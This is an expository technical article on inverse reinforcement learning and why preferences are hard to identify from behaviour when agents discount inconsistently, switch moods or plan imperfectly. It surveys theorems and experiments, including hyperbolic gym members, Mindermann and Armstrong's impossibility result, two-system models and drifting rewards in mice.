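With exponential discounting, a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping, which lowers the Q-values of all the actions in a state by the same amount. Skalse and Abate define *naive potential shaping* as any change to the reward that shifts the naive agent's Q-values in this way, and *sophisticated potential shaping* as the same for the sophisticated agent. They prove that such changes exist for every choice of the amounts (Theorem 5), that the noisy sophisticated policy determines the reward up to sophisticated potential shaping (Theorem 6), and that the noisy naive policy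 determines it up to naive potential shaping (Theorem 7). There is again one free number per state, but no simple formula for the new reward. The observer has to work backwards from the end of the episode, and the result depends on the environment's transitions. Skalse and Abate have no exact result of this kind for resolute agents, whose policy may depend on the time.

The gym shows what this freedom can hide. Both of these rewards give the noisy naive agent the same policy:

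| Reward | Buying | Exercising | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Alternative | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Under either reward, the agent values buying at 1 at the start and exercising at −1 once it is a member. Under the original reward it buys because it expects to exercise, while under the alternative it likes buying for its own sake. We can't distinguish the two rewards by collecting more records of the same behaviour, because both predict the same records.

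The ambiguity does no harm if the observer only wants to predict this agent at this gym. But it matters if a helper wants to make a consistent plan on the agent's behalf, using exponential discounting with γ = 0.9. The best plan under the original reward is to buy a membership and use it, which is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9, whereas the best plan under the alternative is to buy a membership and go home.

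The two rewards stop being equivalent when the discounting changes, because shaping trades present reward for future reward at the agent's own rate. A hyperbolic member gives the next step half the weight of the present one, so a loss of 30 in benefits cancels a gain of 15 in exercising. With γ = 0.9, the lost benefits would be worth 27 and would outweigh the gain.

Theorem 9 generalises this to any *non-trivial* environment, meaning one where some action affects the chance of reaching some state before the end. Nearly every environment is non-trivial. If the agent and the helper give different relative weights to the next step, then for every reward the agent might have, some other reward produces the same behaviour in the agent but a different policy under the helper's discounting. The result covers resolute, naive and sophisticated agents.

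Theorem 8 covers discount functions that may differ only at longer delays, but guarantees the problem in at least one environment rather than in nearly all of them. For example, an exponential discounter with γ = 0.5 gives the next step the same weight as the hyperbolic gym member does, but gives the step after that 1/4 instead of 1/3. This difference matters in the gym environment, where the best plan with γ = 0.5 is to go home at once under the original reward and to buy a membership under the alternative.

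The same difficulty would arise for a consistent agent if the helper used a different discount factor γ. The helper can avoid this by using the agent's own γ, but no exponential weights match those of a hyperbolic agent. Any attempt to replace a hyperbolic agent's reversals with a consistent plan therefore faces the ambiguity.

These theorems prove that a misleading reward exists, but they don't show that it is plausible or that an observer would choose it. They also apply only to behaviour in a single environment. At the gym whose equipment is out of use, the noisy naive agent with β = 1 would buy 27% of the time under the original reward and 73% under the alternative. An observer who saw the agent's behaviour there could tell the two rewards apart, but Cao and colleagues' theorem doesn't guarantee this in general, because it assumes exponential discounting.

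### Choosing among the rewards that fit

An observer who sees the agent in only one environment has to make an assumption to determine the reward. Economists often supply the $n$ missing numbers by fixing the reward for one action in every state, which Kang calls the anchor-action assumption and credits to Magnac and Thesmar. Setting the student's rewards for staying and browsing to zero was an assumption of this kind, and the prediction of 44% for the unreliable bus depends on it.

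Other researchers keep the whole *feasible set*, which contains every reward that fits the observed policy. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts the ways of choosing a policy for a new environment into three groups. "Best-case" methods pick any reward in the set and rely on it being the right one. "Worst-case" methods choose the policy that minimises the largest shortfall across all rewards in the set. "On-average" methods give each reward a weight and minimise the weighted average shortfall.

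Suppose a helper has to decide whether the student should set out when the bus breaks down half the time. Staying has a reward of 0, and $v$ is the unknown value of being at the library. Without entropy bonuses, setting out and then working on arrival is worth 0.245 − $v$/2. A best-case method with $v = 0$ would recommend going, and one with $v = 1.291$ staying.

Worst-case methods need a limit on $v$, because otherwise the possible shortfall is unlimited. Lazzati and Metelli note that it isn't clear what bias this limit introduces, and that the resulting policy may be too conservative and is usually computationally hard to find.

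Averaging is easier, because a policy's expected total is proportional to the reward. With weights $p(r)$ that add up to one, the average shortfall of a policy π is

$$\int p(r)\Big(\max_{\pi'} V^{\pi'}_r - V^{\pi}_r\Big)\,dr = \text{constant} - V^{\pi}_{\bar r}, \qquad \bar r = \int p(r)\, r\, dr$$

The helper can therefore plan with the single average reward $\bar r$. If all rewards in the part of the feasible set under consideration have equal weight, this average is that part's *centroid*. But the helper's recommendation depends on where the set ends. If $v$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, its average is 1 and the helper should recommend staying. If the range is −2 to 2 instead, the average is 0 and the helper should recommend going.

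A common choice is to treat all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli point out that this seemingly neutral assumption favours some policies over others. In the original library example, with ordinary optimality and no discounting, going to the library is optimal for about 64% of rewards, because going leads to a choice between two further rewards and the better of two random rewards tends to be positive. Before seeing any of the student's behaviour, an observer who started from this assumption would already expect the student to go.

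Lazzati and Metelli instead construct a bounded set of rewards in which every possible policy corresponds to an equal volume. They derive a closed-form expression for the centroid of the part that fits the observed policy, for optimal, soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational agents, and give an algorithm that estimates it from recorded behaviour alone. This removes one arbitrary preference, but the set depends on the environment where the agent was observed, and treating policies equally in that environment provides no evidence about the agent's reward. Their criterion also assumes that the set contains the agent's own reward. If the agent has two moods, the policy averaged over them still has a feasible set, but that set may not contain the agent's reward in either mood.

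### Feasible sets without an optimal demonstrator

Lapses in pursuing a single goal are easier to accommodate than different goals. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) considers several imperfect demonstrators who share a true reward. For each demonstrator, the observer specifies a limit ε on how far the expected total reward falls short of the best possible. The feasible set contains the rewards under which every demonstrator's shortfall stays within its limit.

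Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the new demonstrator spends enough time on state–action pairs that nobody else has visited and has a small enough limit. With rewards scaled to be non-negative and add up to 1, the limit must be below the share of time spent on new pairs divided by the number of pairs already visited. For example, if the others have visited ten pairs and the new demonstrator spends 20% of the time on new ones, the limit must be below 0.02.

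They also bound how far the truly optimal policy can be from optimal under any surviving reward. If the demonstrators' limits are small and some mixture of their occupancy measures is close to the optimal one, the truly optimal policy is nearly optimal under every surviving reward. So two people who each do half of a task well can together reveal information about the reward that neither reveals alone. A second result doesn't require any demonstrator to be near the optimum, as long as their behaviour is varied enough to rule out the wrong rewards.

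In the same setting, Kim and colleagues construct cases in which a maximum-entropy method keeps a fixed error even as their own bound becomes arbitrarily small. They explain that such methods tend to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, whether or not it is a good idea. This is the intended result when the goal is to match behaviour, and is a fault only if the observer wants to know what the demonstrators were trying to do.

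An observer could apply this approach to one person by treating each mood as a separate demonstrator. The student's idle days would then count as poor attempts at the same goal as the diligent ones, with a generous limit on how poor they can be. Even if the student wants something different on idle days, the observer will still find rewards that fit, because a reward that is the same for every action makes every policy optimal and so satisfies any set of limits. The method therefore can't rule out a shared goal by finding that no reward fits.

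## Why the separate preferences are harder to identify

On idle days, the student could be pursuing the diligent goal badly or pursuing a different goal. Someone who only wants to match the student's behaviour doesn't need to know which, but someone who wants to recover the separate preferences has to choose between these two explanations and many others.

### What the observer has to recover

A full reconstruction has five parts:

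- the number of components
- the reward that each component pursues
- how often each component is active, or how much weight it has if the agent combines them
- the rule by which the agent switches from one component to another
- how well the agent pursues each reward, including its noise, its discounting and any biases

Suppose the observer already knows that the student has two moods, that each mood lasts all day, and that λ = 1. There are three kinds of day (staying at home, browsing and working), so a record of single days contains only two independent frequencies. There are nine unknowns, namely four rewards for each mood and the odds between the moods, so seven remain free. Four of these are the state values that potential shaping leaves open, two for each mood, and they would remain free even if the observer could see the moods. The other three are free because the observer can't see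 the moods. By the same count, a single matched reward has two free numbers and a three-mood account has twelve.

Seeing the moods would also not be enough to compare their rewards, because the scale of each mood's rewards depends on its λ. Suppose a helper wants a single plan for every day and gives the two moods equal weight. With λ = 1 in both moods, going and working is worth 2.09 on a diligent day and −2.46 on an idle one. The average is −0.18, so the helper should recommend staying at home, which is worth 0. If λ is actually 2 on diligent days, going and working is worth 4.18 on those days and 0.86 on average, so the helper should recommend it instead.

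### Three accounts of one student

The student stays home on 40% of days, goes and browses on 16.5%, and goes and works on 43.5%. At least three accounts reproduce these figures exactly. The student may have the two original moods, or may pursue a single reward with some noise. Or they may have three fixed moods, one for each kind of day, and be completely predictable in each.

The accounts predict different results if a friend took the student to the library every morning. The noisy student would work on 72.5% of days, the same rate as on any other visit. The student with two moods would work on 90% of diligent days and 20% of idle ones, or 55% overall. The student with three fixed moods would work on somewhere between 43.5% and 83.5% of days. The figure is uncertain because nobody has seen this student at the library in the stay-at-home mood.

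Records of ordinary days can separate the accounts only if moods last:

| Account | Works if taken to the library every day | Has the same kind of day twice running, if each mood lasts two days |
|---|---|---|
| One noisy reward | 72.5% | 38% |
| Two moods | 55% | 61% |
| Three fixed moods | 43.5% to 83.5% | 100% |

The last column settles the matter only if no mood changes overnight. Suppose the student has two moods, each lasting two days. An observer who prefers the three fixed moods can still explain the record by letting the mood change between the two days. A working mood would have to follow another working mood 76% of the time, and the observer can choose the other probabilities to fit the record too. Fixed moods with an unrestricted switching rule can explain any record, because the observer can infer each day's mood from what the student did that day.

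The noise in the first account could also come from limited information, rather than a liking for randomness or hidden influences. Rawat and Rust mention work by Matějka and McKay in which a person first decides how much to find out about the options. If entropy measures the effort of getting information, the person's choices again follow the softmax formula, although this result covers only a single choice. The student might therefore be idle on some days because they hadn't looked into what the day's work involved.

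### Preferences and the ability to pursue them

So far, we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent turns a reward into behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, any rule that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. To simplify the problem, they assume that the policy is deterministic and that the observer fully knows both the policy and the environment.

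Their first theorem is that every reward $R$ is compatible with every policy π. To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Without some restriction on the planner, behaviour therefore provides no information about the reward.

An obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Consider the self-employed person from the first section, who works when rested and idles when tired. Three very simple pairs fit this policy:

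| Pair | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 for working when rested or idling when tired, 0 otherwise | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Works when rested and idles when tired, whatever the reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 for working when rested or idling when tired, 0 otherwise | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

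Mindermann and Armstrong call such pairs degenerate. In a talk about the result, Armstrong said that under the fully rational explanation, every decision of our lives is the best we could have made.

To measure simplicity, they use Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. The argument then has three steps:

1. Take the simplest pair $(p, R)$ that fits. A program that produces this pair needs only a short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to produce the policy π.
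2. A program that produces π needs only another short instruction to produce any of the degenerate pairs. For the fully rational pair, the instruction is to give 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else, and to add the planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
3. If $c$ is the length of the extra instructions, and $(p_d, R_d)$ is a degenerate pair, then

$$K(p_d, R_d) \le K(p, R) + c$$

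The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as the simplest pair that fits. For a similar reason, the observer can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward from its opposite. Given any pair that fits, the observer can reverse the sign of the reward and use a planner that reverses it back before planning. The new pair also fits, and its program is only slightly longer.

This ambiguity could leave a helper with a plan far worse than the best one. Some reward puts the best and worst policies furthest apart. A plan that does well under that reward does badly under its negative, because every total changes sign. So whatever the helper does, its plan falls short of the best by at least half of the largest possible shortfall under one of these two rewards. The observer can't rule out either, because every reward fits the behaviour.

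### What the theorem leaves open

Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. These results don't show this, and the arguments for it are informal. One argument is that a reasonable account of a person has to specify each bias precisely. In anchoring experiments, for example, people who had been thinking about the last digits of their social security number let those digits affect how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another is that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person, who may answer differently if the questions come in a different order. The conjecture seems plausible for humans but is false for some toy agents, such as the self-employed person, whose true reward and planner take only a few lines to describe.

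The theorem also depends on the programming language. A language could be designed so that the symbol "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair takes pages to write. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which instructions like "take the action with the highest reward" are short. They acknowledge that nobody has a settled definition of a reasonable language.

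Physicists face the same ambiguity when they explain a record of planetary motion by laws and starting positions, but they can resolve it by experiment. A "law" that produced the recorded motion from any starting position would fit the record just as well as the real explanation, and would be nearly as short. Physicists can test such a law by starting a system in different positions and observing how it moves. The equivalent test for a person would be to give them a different reward and watch how they act, which an observer can't do. Paying the person to work doesn't solve this, because the observer has to assume that they want the money. An anti-rational person who hated money would respond in the same way.

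Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply these assumptions. They point out that people often agree about what others want and where others go wrong. If the theorem applies to people as well as machines, this agreement must come from assumptions that people already share.

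Restricting the planner is one such assumption. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), an earlier version of the same paper, discusses work by Evans and colleagues that considers only six planners: noisily rational, naive and sophisticated agents, each with or without full knowledge of which restaurants are open. Armstrong and Mindermann find it unsurprising that inference works well with so few candidates, none of them anti-rational. Even then, some conclusions have the form "either the noise is very high or the agent is naive", because an agent that cares little which restaurant it visits behaves much like a noisy one.

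Other data could also help, but only with some assumption about how to interpret them. In the comments on another post by Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the human brain would solve the problem. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless the observer also had a way to read beliefs, preferences and biases from the model.

The theorem applies even to an agent with one reward. Shifting preferences give the observer more ways to make the same mistake. The student's idle days might come from a different reward or from a worse planner, such as one that gives in to distraction. One reward with two planners fits the behavior as well as two rewards with one planner, so the observer can't tell whether the student's preferences shift at all.

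### A model that is only slightly wrong

In practice, researchers choose a planner that seems realistic and then fit the reward. Steinhardt and Evans argue in an Alignment Forum post that a small error in the planner can lead to a badly wrong reward, even when the model predicts behaviour well.

Suppose somebody spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring tasks will correctly predict 99% of the days. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but if it gets the details slightly wrong and mispredicts two days, it scores only 98%. An observer who picks the model with the better predictions will then pick the wrong one. The error shows if a shortcut to the goal appears, because the chosen model predicts that the person will keep doing the boring task.

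One reply is that a model with the right goal should predict the details better. For example, someone studying for an exam reads different pages from someone reading for fun. Steinhardt and Evans consider this reasonable but give a counterexample from the history of language modelling. Linguists describe sentences as trees, yet models that treated a sentence as a chain of words predicted the next word better than models built on trees.

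In the main example, which concerns time-inconsistent discounting, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. The work lowers her utility by 1, and finishing earlier is very slightly better. She puts it off until the last day and then does it. A consistent agent without noise would do the task on the first day or never, so under a model that assumes noisy optimality, each day of delay is evidence that Alice doesn't care. By the sixth day, the model gives a high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort. When she finally does the work, her whole record is explained as noise, and the model's estimate of what the task is worth returns to roughly where it started. A model that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never gives a high probability to Alice not caring.

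The more flexible model avoids a confident mistake, but it can also explain the same record in more ways. A gym member who assigns the benefits of exercise a value of 30 but halves it because they come later will exercise exactly as often as one who assigns them a value of 15 and doesn't discount them. This adds to the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate found for an observer who already knows the agent's discounting.

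Mistaken beliefs cause similar errors. Someone who walks to a café and finds it closed may have wanted a coffee, but an observer who assumes they knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk. Such errors could also produce a spurious component. If the student goes to the library on some days only because they wrongly believe a friend will be there, an observer might infer a separate sociable mood.

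Skalse notes that there has been little research on how sensitive inverse reinforcement learning is to errors of this kind. He writes that modellers can reduce these errors by building more of what psychologists know about people into the model by hand, or by learning the model from data. The theorem above still applies if they learn it from behaviour alone.

### When the data are unlimited

Some of these difficulties would disappear if observers had a complete record of one person, but Steinhardt and Evans point out that they often have brief snapshots of many people instead. If a candidate's support rises by 2 percentage points between two polls of different people, 2% of voters may have switched to the candidate, or 6% may have switched to them and 4% away. Similarly, surveying different students each day would show their average behaviour but not the switching rule.

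In another post on the Alignment Forum, Christiano describes the "easy goal inference problem", in which the observer has unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The observer has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

Christiano argues that better predictions don't help to identify a person's mistakes. The table already predicts the person's choices perfectly, which is enough to imitate them. An assistant that is supposed to do better than the person needs to know which choices were mistakes, and the table doesn't label them. Christiano therefore calls the model of mistakes "the main affair". He expects that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is no easier than describing their behaviour in full. He notes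 that reproductive success might be a principled answer to what the human brain optimises, but that nobody is looking for that answer.

Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people are close to rational and a simple model of their errors is about right. The pooled taxi routes in an earlier section are an example. He doubts that the approach would work for designing a city or running a company.

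Steinhardt and Evans illustrate the same difficulty with Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment were available. He may be in denial about the risks, or may think he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking makes correct predictions about what he would do in a wide range of situations, including many hypothetical ones, but they still think an assistant shouldn't offer him cigarettes. They mention a proposal to give more weight to choices that people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period. For someone with shifting moods, this would mean trusting the mood in which they reflect most. That is also a normative assumption, and the idle student might not accept it.

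### Repeated observation while a mood lasts

An observer who assumes a planner still has to separate the components' behaviour, which is often possible. Several observations of the agent in the same mood help most.

Suppose each of the student's moods lasts three days, and the observer knows when each three-day run begins. The student works on 43.5% of days, on both of the first two days in 33.0% of runs, and on all three days in 26.6%. Call these shares $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$. If there are two moods, their probabilities of a working day are the two solutions of some equation $x^2 = ax + b$. Averaging this equation over the moods, and then doing the same after multiplying it by $x$, gives

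$$m_2 = a\,m_1 + b, \qquad m_3 = a\,m_2 + b\,m_1$$

With the unrounded shares, $a = 0.87$ and $b = -0.0486$, so the solutions are 0.81 and 0.06, the true figures for diligent and idle days. The overall share of 43.5% lies halfway between them, so the moods are equally common.

Two-day runs wouldn't have been enough. A second student, who is in one mood 40% of the time and works on 89% of those days and 13% of the others, has the same $m_1$ and $m_2$ as the original. Three-day runs distinguish the two students, because the original works on exactly one of the three days in 12% of runs, compared with 19% for the second. If the student might have three moods and the observer records only whether they work, the runs have to last at least five days.

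Economists have studied the general problem, calling the components *types* and usually assuming that each person keeps the same type throughout the record. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, show that three observations of each person are enough to identify the types in a simple case where choices lead to the same outcomes for every type. People's circumstances must take at least as many values as there are types, and the types must respond differently enough to changes in circumstances. If each choice also depends on the last one, they require six observations. The observer then looks only at people whose first, third and fifth observations have the same value, so that the second, fourth and sixth provide three independent clues to the person's type.

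Higgins and Jochmans (2023), in *Identification Of Mixtures Of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, argue that this isn't enough when choices depend on earlier ones, because the observer doesn't know how to match types across situations. Suppose the observer has learned that the student goes to the library on 90% of days in one mood and 30% in the other, and that once there, the student works with probability 0.9 in one mood and 0.2 in the other. Matching these the wrong way round would imply that the student works on 22.5% of days instead of 43.5%. An earlier solution was to assume an ordering, for instance that the student is also more likely to work once there in the mood with more library visits, but Higgins and Jochmans note that such an assumption may be hard to justify.

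They prove that four observations are enough without one, under three conditions:

- In every situation, no type's probabilities for what comes next are a weighted combination of the other types' probabilities.
- For every situation, any two types differ in how likely they are to return to it by some route.
- There is one situation that some route connects to each of the others, and every type sometimes takes that route.

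The last condition solves the matching problem because the observer can follow each type along the connecting routes. Under the first condition, the observer can also determine the number of types from the data. With three possible situations, four observations are enough to separate up to three types, and six are enough to separate up to nine.

These theorems assume that the observer knows the exact frequency of every sequence, which in practice requires many people or runs. The theorems recover each type's behaviour, but to infer a reward from that behaviour, the observer still has to choose a planner and a number for each state.

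### Signals, new settings and limits on switching

An outside signal of the mood can replace some of the repeated observations. Suppose the student gets up early on 80% of diligent days and 20% of idle ones, and that getting up early is otherwise unrelated to whether they work. They then work on 66% of early days and 21% of late ones. An observer who treated every early day as diligent and every late day as idle would understate the difference between the moods. An observer who knew the signal was right 80% of the time could correct for this and recover the true rates of work, 81% on diligent days and 6% on idle ones. If the observer doesn't know how reliable the signal is, a second independent signal can help. The two signals and the day's work then provide three separate clues to the same mood, much as three days in a row would.

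Watching the student in a new setting can also rule out some accounts. If a friend actually took them to the library every day, two months of records would usually distinguish the 72.5% that the noisy account predicts from the 55% that the two original moods predict, assuming the trip doesn't change the student's mood. But the observer can't learn from new settings which planner is correct. Mindermann and Armstrong stress that the ambiguity they describe differs from the usual ones because seeing the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily resolve it.

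All of these methods work better if the observer can limit, even loosely, how often moods change. Suppose two moods are equally common and the mood has a 10% chance of changing each morning. The student then works on both Monday and Tuesday 30.2% of the time, and on both Monday and Wednesday 27.9% of the time. If the days were independent, the figure would be 18.9%. The excess over that figure falls from 11.25 points to 9, or by a fifth for each extra day. Extrapolating back by one day gives an excess of 14.06 points and a total of 33.0%, which is how often the student would work on both days if the mood never changed between them. The observer therefore learns both how quickly the moods change and how much they differ.

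The calculation assumes that the chance of a mood change is the same every morning. If that chance could vary freely, the three fixed moods would fit again. Some methods therefore favour explanations with few switches, which is sensible if moods usually last. But if the student's mood is independent from one morning to the next, these methods can favour a single noisy reward, which has no switches.

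## Methods that reconstruct the components, and what they found

To recover an agent's components, researchers must first decide what kind to look for. One approach is to assume a particular bias and estimate its strength together with the agent's preferences.

### False beliefs and hyperbolic discounting

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, took this approach to people who walk through a small grid of streets in search of a meal. In their model, a person has a utility for each restaurant, beliefs about which restaurants are open, a discount rate $k$ and a level of noise. The person may plan consistently, or may be a naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounter. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ after a delay of $d$ steps has the expected utility

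$$EU_d(s,a) = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[EU_{d+1}(s',a')\big]$$

and the person chooses by the softmax formula with $d = 0$. The naive and sophisticated versions differ only in how the person predicts the next action, $a'$: the naive person uses a delay of $d+1$, and the sophisticated person a delay of zero.

In one example, Alice sets off towards a vegetarian café but goes into a donut store on the way. The store has a nearer branch, so a consistent person who wanted a donut would have gone there. Suppose that $k = 1$, a donut is worth 6, the two branches are four and five steps away, and the café is seven steps away. Alice heads for the café only if its value $c$ satisfies $c/8 > 6/5$, which means $c > 9.6$. When she is one step from the second branch, the café is three steps away, and she gives in only if $c/4 < 6/2$, which means $c < 12$. An observer who knew the other numbers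 and was sure that Alice was naive could conclude that the café is worth between 9.6 and 12.

Evans and colleagues treat all of these numbers as unknown. They first assume that every value within certain limits is equally likely, then compute how probable each combination is given the route. As noted earlier, Alice's route fits either a naive person or a very noisy one. If she is naive, she must prefer the café, but only moderately. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the donut store. She may be a sophisticated discounter, or may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

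In a third example, the person takes three trips, eating donuts on two and reaching the café once, by Beth's route. The model gives a 59% probability that this person prefers the café. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the café trip as noise.

Alice and Beth are invented and have no true preferences to check these inferences against, so Evans and colleagues compared the inferences with people's judgements. In the first experiment, 120 subjects knew that the person had correct beliefs and had already chosen the café twice. They gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the person gave in to temptation or avoided it. In the second, 71 subjects without this information wrote their own explanations. False beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above time inconsistency, as they did in the model.

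The third experiment was less conclusive. After seeing the three trips, 27 of 50 subjects (54%) inferred a preference for the café, but an even split is within the reported margin of error of 7 points. People apparently don't just assume that someone prefers what they choose most often, but the result hardly shows that they infer the opposite.

Agreement between the model and the subjects also shows only that they share assumptions about human biases. Since behaviour alone can't determine both preferences and biases, the subjects could all be wrong in the same way. Evans and colleagues call for other standards of comparison. Later theory, such as Skalse and Abate's theorems, has dealt more with what remains ambiguous even when the observer knows the agent's bias.

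### An agent with two systems

In *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, Peysakhovich (2019) explains reversed plans by a conflict between a fast, automatic system 1 and a slower, deliberate system 2, which have different rewards and discount factors. The agent maximises system 2's reward minus a *control cost*, which is ψ times the value system 1 loses when the agent doesn't take the action system 1 prefers.

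For a person on a diet, a donut gives system 1 a reward of 1 and system 2 a reward of −1, while a kale smoothie gives them 0 and 1. If the person eats the snack immediately, the donut is worth −1 and the kale is worth 1 − ψ, so they choose kale only if ψ is at most 2. If they choose now but eat $d$ steps later, the limit on ψ rises to $2(\gamma_2/\gamma_1)^d$, because system 1 discounts its loss more heavily.

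Peysakhovich's simulations use $\gamma_1 = 0.6$, $\gamma_2 = 0.99$ and ψ = 5. With these values, the limit is 2 for an immediate snack, 3.3 for a snack one step away and about 5.4 for a snack two steps away. The agent therefore picks the donut when both snacks are close, but commits to kale from two steps away. On a grid that contains both snacks, the agent eats the donut if it starts close to it, and otherwise walks around the donut to reach the kale.

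Peysakhovich generated 50 noisy trajectories from every starting square and gave the observer the true discount factors. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning still inferred that the agent liked donuts, because the method has no other way to explain why an agent next to a donut eats it. A helper that relied on this inference would give the person a donut when system 2 would prefer nothing. He acknowledges that calling this a mistake assumes that system 2's reward is the person's true one.

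With the correct two-system model, the observer correctly inferred that only system 1 likes donuts. Results were mixed when the observer used a slightly wrong version of the model. The naive version calculates system 1's losses as though its preferred choices will be made from the next step on, while the sophisticated version takes the agent's actual later choices into account. The sophisticated model ranked a naive agent's rewards correctly, but the naive model got a sophisticated agent's rewards wrong. When fitting the model, methods that improved the estimates in small steps ended in poor solutions, so Peysakhovich had to use a slower global search.

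A single reward also describes the naive version exactly. With discount factor $\gamma_2$, the agent behaves as if its reward for each step were system 2's reward minus the control cost, which penalizes each step that system 1 would not have chosen. This reward would reproduce the agent's behaviour on this grid, but the penalties depend on where the donut is, so they would be wrong if somebody moved it.

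### Rewards that drift

Other methods leave the planner alone and let the reward change. In 2022, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, applied this idea to mice in a labyrinth. They write the reward at time $t$ as a weighted sum of a few *goal maps*:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_{k} \alpha_{k,t}\, u_k(s)$$

Each map $u_k$ gives every place in the maze a fixed number. A water map, for example, might have a high number at the water port and low numbers elsewhere. The weights $\alpha_{k,t}$ change as the mouse drinks or gets tired, and the model assumes they change gradually.

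At each moment, the mouse follows the soft-optimal policy for its current reward, as though this reward would last. Like a naive discounter, it never plans for the fact that it will soon want to go home. The fitting procedure alternates between adjusting the maps to make the recorded choices more probable, with the weights fixed, and adjusting the weights, with the maps fixed.

The data came from an experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues, in which two groups of ten mice explored a maze with 127 locations in the dark for seven hours. Only one group was thirsty, and only that group had a water port. Each mouse made more than a hundred trips from its home cage. Ashwood and colleagues selected about 200 similar trips from each group, fitted the model to 80% of them and kept the rest for testing.

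For the thirsty mice, the method recovered a water map and a home map. The reward for water started high, and the reward for home overtook it after about six seconds. For the other mice, it recovered a home map and a second map with reward in much of the maze but not at home, which was interpreted as a motive to explore.

The model predicted the test trips much better than two methods with a fixed reward, including the 2008 method of Ziebart and colleagues. With the fitted dynamic model, 191 of 200 simulated mice reached the water in the time that real mice needed, compared with 199 of 200 real mice and none of the simulated mice with a fixed reward. The test trips also helped determine the number of maps and other settings, so the reported fit is probably somewhat optimistic, but this could hardly explain such a large gap.

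A more serious limitation is that the fixed-reward models had only the mouse's location as the state, so they had to assign the same choice probabilities at a junction whether the mouse was heading to the water or coming back. The comparison shows that a mouse's choices depend on something besides where it is. This could be a change in its preferences or a fixed preference for drinking when thirsty. Distinguishing the two would have required a fixed-reward model whose state included whether the mouse had already drunk.

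The individual maps are less certain than the total reward. Doubling a map and halving its weights leaves the total reward unchanged, as does reversing the sign of both. Replacing the water and home maps with their sum and difference can also leave it unchanged at every moment, if the weights are adjusted to compensate. In simulations on a small grid, Ashwood and colleagues therefore had to realign the recovered maps and weights with the true ones before comparing them. After realignment they matched closely, a check that isn't possible for real mice because there are no known true maps. However, a model with three maps predicted the simulated choices as well as one with the correct number, two.

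### Rewards that switch

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) presents one of the newer methods that use sudden switches instead of gradual change. A 2025 method called SWIRL, which Sheng and colleagues cite, combines switching rewards with dependence on the animal's history. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) still uses gradual change. It first breaks behaviour into recurring patterns, then converts the changing weights on these patterns into a changing reward.

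Many changing rewards can fit the same behaviour, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* gives an algorithm that finds the one with the fewest switches. It assumes a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1, a known final step and a known policy $\pi_t$ for every step. One reward $r$ explains a stretch of time if there are value functions $v_t$ such that

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a|s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, v_{t+1}(s') + v_t(s)$$

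for every step $t$ in the stretch. This is the formula from the existence theorem, except that the values may vary over time while the reward may not. The equations are linear, so a computer can quickly check whether they have a solution.

The algorithm starts at the final step and finds the longest stretch ending there that one reward can explain. It places a switch at the beginning of that stretch and repeats from there. Extending each stretch as far as possible can't create extra switches, because a reward that explains a long stretch also explains any part of it. The values at the boundary don't matter, since potential shaping can adapt an earlier reward to any of them.

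A change in behaviour doesn't always count as a switch. In the holiday example, one reward explained why the self-employed person worked more often when the next day didn't matter. The algorithm would therefore report no switch if the person started working more often as a known final day approached.

Tests on a simulated five-by-five grid show how much data the method needs. The true reward switched five times in 50 steps, and each row below averages over ten random reward sequences:

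| Trajectories | Switches found |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

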